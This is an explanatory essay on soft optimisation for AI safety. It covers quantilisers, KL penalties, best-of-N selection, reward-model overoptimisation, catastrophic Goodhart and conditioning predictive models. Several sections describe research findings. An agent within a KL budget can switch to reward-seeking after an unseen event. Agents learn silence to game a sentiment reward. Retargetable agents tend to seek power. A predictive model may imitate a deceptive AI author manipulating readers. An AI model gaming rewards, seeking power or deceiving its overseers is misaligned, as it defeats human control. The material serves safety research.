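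Errors in the AI's own model cause similar trouble. In the earlier example, such an error gave a bizarre plan a probability of 1 in 1,024. A 0.01-quantiliser could choose that plan nearly 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantiliser about 98% of the time. A quantiliser is therefore safer if it can sample its base distribution from real behaviour instead of estimating it, although people's behaviour may not include anything useful for a new task.

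The base distribution also affects whether a quantiliser will build a maximiser, as a satisficer might. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely. If building a maximiser has a base probability of one in a billion, the probability that a 0.01-quantiliser does it is at most one in ten million. But Gillen warns that quantilisers aren't always reflectively stable, so one that rewrites itself might still become a maximiser. He suggests penalising plans that would give the AI much more power than expected. A commenter replied that quantilisers can be reflectively stable, and that Alex Appel's work on this should be public soon.

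### Do quantilisers seek power?

Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and options, so a maximiser may seek power whatever its goal is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that many other kinds of agent have the same tendency. This result matters for quantilisers because it doesn't require an agent to choose the best option.

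The game Pac-Man, in which a character collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, illustrates the argument. Suppose the character can turn left and die, or turn right and choose between a cherry and an apple. If these three outcomes have different utilities, there are six ways to rank them. Dying ranks highest in two, and one of the fruits ranks highest in the other four. A maximiser therefore turns right under most rankings, because there are more outcomes on that side.

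Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its utilities can change which outcomes it chooses. They prove that if swapping utilities can always redirect an agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, the agent chooses the larger set for at least half of the utility assignments that lead to a clear preference. The fraction is higher when there are more ways to redirect the agent. Staying alive and keeping options open usually make more outcomes available, so they conclude that retargetable agents tend to seek power.

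This applies to a quantiliser whose base distribution gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3. If q is also 1/3, the quantiliser always takes the outcome with the highest utility, so it stays alive for four of the six assignments, as a maximiser does.

A quantiliser with parameter q can make an outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, whatever its utilities are. Suppose the base distribution gives dying a probability of 0.98 and staying alive to get either of two fruits a probability of 0.01 each. If q is 0.5, the quantiliser stays alive at most 4% of the time (0.02/0.5). In a more realistic case, where taking control of a power grid has a base probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser does it at most once in 10,000 times. Many different goals might push the probability up to that limit.

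### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee. Gillen proposes setting q according to how accurate the proxy utility is on ordinary plans. Designers could in principle set it by deciding how much hidden harm they would accept, but he points out that they don't know how much harm a plan would do or how much would be too much.

Suppose the proxy utility of an ordinary plan is off by at most k on average. The size of an error can't be negative, so the same rule applies as for hidden costs, and the quantiliser's average error is at most k/q. Its expected true utility is therefore at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. The designers can choose the q that maximises this lower bound.

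For example, suppose the plans in the base distribution have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true utility is

1 − q/2 − k/q

This is highest when q = √(2k). The table shows the guarantee for k = 0.005.

| q | Average score | Largest average error | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
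| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.005 | 0.9975 | 1 | None |

Selecting the top 1% guarantees only 0.495, the same as imitating the base distribution, because the larger possible error cancels the higher score. The best choice is the top 10%. If the designers improved the proxy until k was 0.00005, the best choice would be the top 1%, with a guarantee of 0.99. An AI that knows more about what people want can therefore safely optimise harder.

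#### When the scores are uncertain

Gillen's own version is more general. The AI doesn't have a single score for each plan, but a probability distribution over what the plan's true utility might be. It works as follows:

1. Learn this distribution from examples that people have rated.
2. Test it on other rated examples from ordinary behaviour, and use the results to put an upper limit on its average surprisal at the true ratings.
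3. For any other way of choosing plans, use the 1/q rule to work out how much higher that average could be.
4. List all the utility functions that are consistent with this limit.
5. Choose plans in the way that gives the highest expected utility under the worst function on the list.

This method measures the surprisal of utilities rather than plans. Surprisal is high when people's ratings differ greatly from the AI's predictions. Probability densities can be greater than 1, which makes some surprisals negative, so Gillen adds a constant to remove the negative values before applying the 1/q rule.

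A quantiliser is often, but not always, the best way to choose plans. If the AI is very uncertain about the highest-scoring plans, the best method leaves out some of them and chooses from those with slightly lower scores. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to stay away from an extreme, except that it avoids suspiciously high scores rather than suspiciously low surprisal.

#### How tight the limit has to be

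Gillen's method would be useful only if designers could get a tight limit on the proxy's errors. He mentions a system for recognising handwritten digits whose error rate was estimated at 1.8% but could be proved only to be below about 16%. In the example with evenly spread scores, a true average error of 0.018 would allow a guarantee of 0.81. If the designers could prove only that the error was below 0.16, they would have to use a q of about 0.57, and the guarantee would fall to 0.43. Testing the AI on fresh examples can give a tighter limit, but only for plans like the ones in the test.

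Gillen tried the method only on artificial examples, with an invented limit more than ten times the actual error. He also admits that people would be tempted to bypass it, because it makes an AI less capable. An AI with a q of 0.57 would be little better than the people it learned from, and its owners might lower q long before they had evidence that this was safe.

Another difficulty is that the AI's starting beliefs may be wrong. An AI with correct beliefs about how reliable its proxy was could allow for the errors, and Goodhart's law wouldn't be a problem. But *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a project on the same approach, describes situations in which a mistake in those beliefs makes a large difference to the true utility the AI achieves.

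Similar questions arise in more practical work on language models. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study a method that samples several answers from a reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Because the method's success depends critically on the quality of that reward, they analyse a softer version that doesn't always return the top answer.

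## Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models already limit how hard they optimise a proxy. They start with a model that imitates human writing, called the reference model, and tune it or filter its answers to get higher scores. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because reward models make mistakes, developers try to raise the score without moving far from what the reference model would write. They usually do this by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or by best-of-N selection.

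### A penalty on distance

KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved. If P₀(y) is the reference model's probability for an output y, and P(y) is the tuned model's, the KL divergence is the sum over all outputs of

P(y) × ln(P(y)/P₀(y))

With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

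where β sets the price of moving away.

The KL divergence also equals the average surprisal of the tuned model's outputs under the reference model, minus the tuned model's own entropy. Penalising it therefore discourages surprising outputs and rewards variety. Suppose the reference model tosses the 70% coin 100 times. A tuned model that always returns 100 heads has an average surprisal of 51.5 bits and no entropy, so its divergence is 51.5 bits. A tuned model that keeps the 70% odds has an average surprisal of 88.1 bits and the same entropy, so its divergence is zero. The penalty thus favours ordinary draws over the least surprising output, much as Yudkowsky advised.

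*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best model under this objective. Differentiating with respect to each output's probability, while keeping the total at 1, gives

r(y) − β × (ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) + 1) + constant = 0

where r(y) is the reward. Rearranged, this means that P(y) is proportional to

P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

So an extra β of reward makes up for one nat of surprisal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence.

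For the four footbridges, with β = 1 and some invented rewards, the formula gives these results:

| Design | Reference probability | Reward | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber beam | 50% | 0 | 22.4% |
| Steel beam | 25% | 1 | 30.5% |
| Stone arch | 12.5% | 2 | 41.5% |
| Rope suspension | 12.5% | 0 | 5.6% |

We can now add the living willow, with a reference probability of one in a million. Its tuned probability is about 1% if the reward model gives it 10, and 99.5% if the reward model gives it 20. A large enough error in the reward can overcome any reference probability above zero.

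### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection needs no further training. It draws N answers from the reference model, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score.

Best-of-N sampling can return an answer only if it is among the N draws from the reference model, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under that model. Best-of-N therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, which is the same limit as for a quantiliser with q = 1/N.

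*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the exact effect. Rank all possible answers by reward, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given answer. The winner ranks at or below u only if all N draws do, which has a probability of u^N. Differentiating this shows that best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by

N × u^(N−1)

If we ignore ties, the multiplier for N = 100 is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile, and practically zero at the median.

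A 0.01-quantiliser, by contrast, multiplies the probability of everything in the top 1% by 100 and excludes the rest. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. It also stays slightly closer to the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL divergence is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 3.62 nats for N = 100, while the quantiliser's divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

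### What one nat allows

KL divergence is an average, so a small value can hide a huge increase in the probability of a rare event. Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophic answer one time in a million. A tuned model gives it 10% of the time and makes all its other answers proportionally less likely. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats

The table compares this with what the other methods allow at about the same divergence.

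| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability of the catastrophic answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit alone | 1.06 | 10% |
| Best-of-7 | At most 1.09 | 7 in a million |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.35 | 1.05 | 2.9 in a million |

A model with a KL penalty won't always go this far. Raising the catastrophic answer's probability to 10% is worth the penalty only if that answer's reward is about 11.6 × β higher than the other answers'. But a quantiliser or best-of-N stays within its limit however high the reward is.

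The advantage disappears if the limits are loose. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a model can always give an answer that has a reference probability of 1 in 22,000. A quantiliser with a divergence of 10 nats has q = 1/22,000, so it could always give that answer too.

### The score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

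The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- **Best-of-N:** d × (a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the formula predicts that the whole gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

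Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for how the amount of data affects the results. A larger language model started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

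At any given divergence from the reference model, models trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than models trained without it. The penalty only made them stop diverging earlier, so its effect was much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe divergence limit for one method may not suit the other.

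Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether a KL penalty can protect against the error depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

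If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there is a model with an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as we like. We can construct one by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those outputs contribute at least c to the average reward. As t increases, their probability c/t shrinks, and the KL divergence falls.

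The table shows this for c = 10. The reference probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if heavy-tailed (nats) | KL if light-tailed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a threshold of a million, the heavy-tailed model behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time. If its huge rewards come from errors, its average utility is also about the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the utility are instead both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

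They prove similar results for an AI that picks at random from everything with a reward above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the reward's errors are independent of utility and have a much heavier tail than utility does, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to that of the base distribution. So a quantiliser with a very small q may gain nothing over imitation, even though it still limits how likely rare events can become.

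#### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly followed a rough bell curve, which is light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would increase divergence from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, but a stronger search might find better sequences.

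Light tails don't make a reward model safe, since Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on utility. In their example, utility follows a bell curve, and the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs but has large random errors for mediocre ones. The highest rewards then go to mediocre outputs, so selecting harder for high reward brings average utility back to where it started.

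Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a share-trading AI with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the reference model is only an imitation

The reference model has so far stood for acceptable behaviour, but it only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to an imitation and still do things no person would do.

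Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.5% because its data don't rule it out. A tuned model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, one that considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, so the imitator favours simple explanations. The argument goes as follows:

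1. Take any program that fits what people have done so far.
2. A slightly longer program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before. After that it pursues the tuned agent's reward.
3. Since the event hasn't happened yet, the data fit both programs equally well and can't lower the second one's weight relative to the first.
4. If the extra instructions take k bits, the switching programs keep at least about 2^(−k) of the imitator's total weight. An agent that waits for the event and then behaves like them has a total KL divergence of at most about k bits, however long it continues.

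If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the switching programs would have about a millionth of the weight, and switching would add at most about 14 nats to the divergence from the reference model. A real program would probably need more than 20 bits. But the extra length depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and a rule such as "add up the rewards" is very short.

More data hardly helps, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complex extremely slowly as the record of human behaviour grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

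Nobody can build the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can fit within a KL limit, but not that training will find it. The danger also depends on high reward leading to bad outcomes, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward.

#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the reference model and the environment. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a separate model rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and this rating is the agent's reward. A conversation lasts 256 tokens. They gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and designed the agent so that it couldn't exceed this budget.

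The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so short exchanges in which neither side says anything earn reward repeatedly. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agents with that budget were less consistent, but they also used most of it on silence.

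GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, with these results:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once the teacher has been silent a few times, more silence becomes likely under Mixtral, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Holtzman and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2's loops, where each repetition made the next one more likely. A safety rule based only on the surprisal of each step would soon stop flagging the silence. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence,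 silence was at least as frequent.

They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. But the evidence comes from only six agents on one artificial task. They discarded a seventh agent that hadn't learned to earn much reward. Silence is also simple in itself, so the experiment didn't test whether seeking high reward generally leads to simple behaviour.

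#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference model. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose two equally weighted explanations of a bridge designer's habits remain.

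| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber beam | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Steel beam | 40% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Living willow | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent close to the ordinary imitator could build the willow often, but one with a finite KL divergence from the cautious imitator can't build it at all. If the true explanation is among those the cautious imitator keeps, its probabilities are never higher than the person's, so an agent's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. In theory, the cautious imitator also needs help less and less often as it learns.

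No one knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on the approximation where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that the method would limit how far an AI could surpass people. The method doesn't remove the weakness of KL limits, because the probability of an action that people take one time in a million could still rise to 10% with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats.

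### When more selection starts to hurt

In best-of-N, a larger N gives a better chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how these effects combine. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. Because best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, the average squared error of the answers it returns is at most N × ε². Their typical error is therefore at most

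√N × ε

If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2 for N = 16 and 0.5 for N = 100. At N = 400 the limit is 1, the entire scale, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss actually grows in proportion to √N × ε.

The best N depends on how accurate the reward model is and how often the reference model produces good answers, and both can vary by prompt. Even with the best N, the method can do worse than the best methods. The bound on its loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the bound for the best methods is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors.

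*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) shows that true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it peaks, developers who can measure true reward can find the peak by testing a range of values of N.

Where the peak lies can depend on the most extreme scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the reward model scores right answers higher on average, but its scores for wrong answers are more spread out, and both sets of scores follow bell curves. With few samples the right answers usually win. With many, the highest score is likely to belong to a wrong answer. The change comes at roughly

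N = e^(m²/(2s²))

where m is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If m = 1 and s = 0.5, this is about 7. If s is 0.25, it is about 3,000. A small test could therefore miss the problem completely.

### Which corrections help

Huang and colleagues propose a correction called inference-time pessimism. It replaces the exponential in the KL formula with a straight line, so that an answer's probability is proportional to

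P₀(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ)/β

The method sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, estimating it from a batch of samples. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward, and returns the first one it accepts.

For example, suppose nearly every answer has a reward of 0.1, but one answer, with a reference probability of one in a million, has a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the exponential formula gives the rare answer a probability of 98.5%. The straight-line formula makes it only 19 times as likely as it was under the reference model. This correction therefore limits the probability of rare answers in much the same way as a quantiliser. Its performance also has a guaranteed minimum, no matter how many samples are drawn.

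They tested it with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference model, using 8,192 samples and the best β for the corrected method. The four reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, corrected | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, corrected |
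|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The correction helped most on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where ordinary best-of-N was worse than no selection. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Replacing the weakest reward model with a better one improved accuracy much more than the correction did.

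Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-N, which picks each of the N samples with a probability proportional to e^(λ × reward), where λ now sets the strength of selection. With λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ increases it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Their algorithm chooses λ using a set of answers with known true rewards. It increases λ until a higher proxy reward no longer goes with a higher true reward among the answers the method would return.

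One test used a proxy that was exactly right except on the top 5% of answers, where it was reversed. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned method got around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, with proxies trained on partly wrong preference labels, a well-chosen λ also avoided the decline. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which just imitates the reference model.

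Softening doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The improvement was modest, and no single strength of softening was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error. In another test on GSM8K, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that as N increased, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy with the paper's pessimistic correction kept rising.

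Developers could also just use a smaller N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) set limits on N based on how well the highest proxy scores matched true quality, then tested those limits on fresh data. The gains were similar to those from a form of soft best-of-N. The highest scores were most misleading for code, so a limit chosen for one kind of task may be wrong for another.

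## When the task needs an unusual solution

Keeping an AI close to familiar solutions is a problem when those solutions don't work. Yudkowsky allows that a weird task may need a solution that is at least a little weird. The AI then has to distinguish a solution that is odd because the task requires it from one that is odd for some other reason.

Ordinary tasks raise a simpler version of this problem. The least surprising plan is often to do nothing, because on most days nobody starts a project such as building a bridge. An AI that compared all possible plans by surprisal would tend to leave its task undone, much as the most probable translation was often empty. To avoid this, it has to measure surprisal only among the plans that succeed.

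### Surprise among the plans that work

Suppose a flood has cut off a village and an AI has to get medicine across the river by nightfall. Its base distribution describes what people usually do when a river floods.

| Plan | Base probability | Chance of success | Chosen and successful | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the water to fall | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drive to the next bridge | 6% | 50% | 3% | 66.7% |
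| Row across | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 13.3% |
| Send a drone | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 20% |

The fourth column adds up to 4.5%, which is the chance that someone who chose a plan from the base distribution would deliver the medicine in time. Dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. This is Bayes's rule:

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

Conditioning on success removes waiting, which has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits in the base distribution but no chance of success. The drone's surprisal falls from 6.6 bits to 2.3 because the more familiar plans often fail. Driving is now the least surprising plan, but the drone is no longer bizarre. An AI that drew its plan from the last column would deliver the medicine 54% of the time.

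The AI doesn't have to calculate these probabilities. It can draw a plan from the base distribution, simulate it, and repeat until a simulation succeeds. This takes about 22 attempts on average.

A plan's chance of success can't exceed 1, so conditioning on success makes a plan at most 1/P(success) times as likely, or about 22 times in this example. A quantiliser with q = 0.045 has the same limit. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, conditioning could make a strange plan a million times as likely, and the base distribution would give little protection against such plans.

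### Move 37

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, says it uses a policy network to select moves and a value network to predict the winner, both of them neural networks. AlphaGo learned from thousands of expert games, then played thousands more against versions of itself.

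In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished people who knew Go. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that no experienced human would ever have played it. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but the move convinced him that it was creative.

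AlphaGo could choose such an unlikely move because its search also estimated how well each move would turn out. According to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, this estimate must have been very high to overcome the move's low probability. It came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulations that played the game to the end.

Suppose a quantiliser used human play as its base distribution and gave move 37 the highest score.

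| q | Chance of playing move 37 | Limit on hidden cost, compared with human play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 times |

To play the move reliably, the quantiliser needs a q of about 0.0001. This hardly matters in Go, where a bad move can only lose the game. But the bridge plans cause an average of £1,000 in unforeseen damage, and with the same q that average could rise to as much as £10 million.

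An AI may give up less by avoiding surprise than move 37 suggests, because a more ordinary move might also have won. AlphaGo was looking for the best move it could find. An AI looking for a move that was only good enough would need move 37 only if the familiar moves were losing.

### When success is rare

Conditioning on success can itself lead to strange plans. Suppose a council wants a footbridge by a deadline, and there are two ways to get one. Builders can put one up in the usual way, or someone can steal the next village's bridge. The theft takes one night and has a base probability of 1 in 100,000, whatever the deadline.

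| Deadline | Chance of success by ordinary building | Chance of success by theft | Probability of theft, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% |
| One week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| One night | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

Theft has the same low probability in every row of the base distribution. It becomes the most likely way to succeed in the last row because ordinary building has almost no chance of finishing overnight.

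*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar danger in language models that predict what their training data would contain. Given a prompt, such a model infers what kind of world would have produced that text, then predicts how the text continues. Researchers might therefore prompt a model with the title of a paper they wish existed, and hope that the model will write the paper.

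When prompted with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When the prompt also named a research group, ARC, and called the document a technical report, the model wrote as if it had a solution. But a prompt can only specify what a document looks like, so it can't make the model condition on the solution being correct.

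Asking a model for a very good document may also lead it to imitate an author the user doesn't want. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Similarly, if a model is asked for a complete solution to alignment within a year, it may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the document to manipulate its readers than to people having solved the problem so fast. The model would then write what it predicts such an AI would say.

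Hubinger and colleagues think this could be dangerous even if the model were no more intelligent than a person. Nobody should trust advice from a human researcher who was trying as hard as possible to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

The deceptive AI has the same role as the bridge thief. If it knew what people would ask for, it could produce even very difficult things. The probability of such an AI therefore stays roughly constant as requests get harder, while the chance that humans could fulfill them falls. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a request becomes unsafe once humans are less likely to fulfill it than such an AI is to exist already.

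#### Possible remedies

Hubinger and colleagues examine several remedies and find weaknesses in most. The prompt could describe a world where powerful AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But this can't rule out an AI that already exists and has faked the evidence. Training the model only on older data would lower the probability the model assigns to such an AI, but would also leave out much useful information. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learned never to predict any. But a hostile AI might still manipulate people into writing its message.

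Another possibility is to split a difficult task into parts that people could plausibly complete, and ask for each part separately. This works less well if each answer has to go into the next prompt, because the small probabilities multiply. If each of five steps has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 1 in 100,000. Running many separate requests also gives the model more opportunities to predict a deceptive AI.

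The model might find a more innocent explanation for success. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given an unusually good piece of research could infer that the whole field was further ahead. In the bridge example, army engineers with a portable bridge might be nearby. If the chance that they put it up overnight were 1 in 10,000, the probability of theft, given success, would fall from 91% to 9%. So the danger depends on both how rare success is and which routes to it the AI knows about.

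The last remedy is to ask for no more than the model can deliver. Developers could try a series of less and less likely requests and stop when the answers no longer improve. Asking for more makes a deceptive author more likely without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this limits the whole method. If no conceivable human society could do something, a model asked for it will almost certainly predict an AI doing it.

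An AI that makes plans has an advantage over a model that predicts documents, because a plan includes its unusual steps, while a document may not reveal who wrote it. If a plan involves stealing a bridge, the AI can check that step against the base distribution before conditioning on success. The theft has a surprisal of 16.6 bits under that distribution.

The AI can also check how likely success was to begin with. An entry in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* says the machine should raise an alarm when events with a probability below one in a million seem to matter to its decision. A similar alarm for rare success would warn operators that their request was favouring strange solutions.

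### Choosing the most surprising program

Preferring surprising solutions sometimes seems to work better. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested this on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The tasks came from KernelBench, which supplies a reference program for each task. An automatic test checks whether a new program gives the same results as the reference, then measures how much faster it runs.

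Barnes further trained GPT-OSS-120B, a language model with 120 billion parameters, on 80 similar tasks. The model then wrote 64 programs for each of five new tasks, and Barnes ran the experiment twice, producing ten sets of programs. Each selection rule chose from the correct programs in each set, and a choice counted as a success if the chosen program was faster than the reference.

| Choice among the correct programs | Success rate | Average speed compared with the reference |
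|---|---|---|
| Fastest of all | 100% | 226.9 times |
| Fastest of the three most surprising | 100% | 139.0 times |
| Most surprising | 80% | 41.2 times |
| Random | 59.2% | 30.0 times |
| Least surprising | 50% | 11.6 times |

According to Barnes, a model's probabilities reflect how common a piece of code is, not how good it is. Simple code is common in the training data, while code that experts have adapted to particular hardware is rare, so the least surprising program is likely to be simple.

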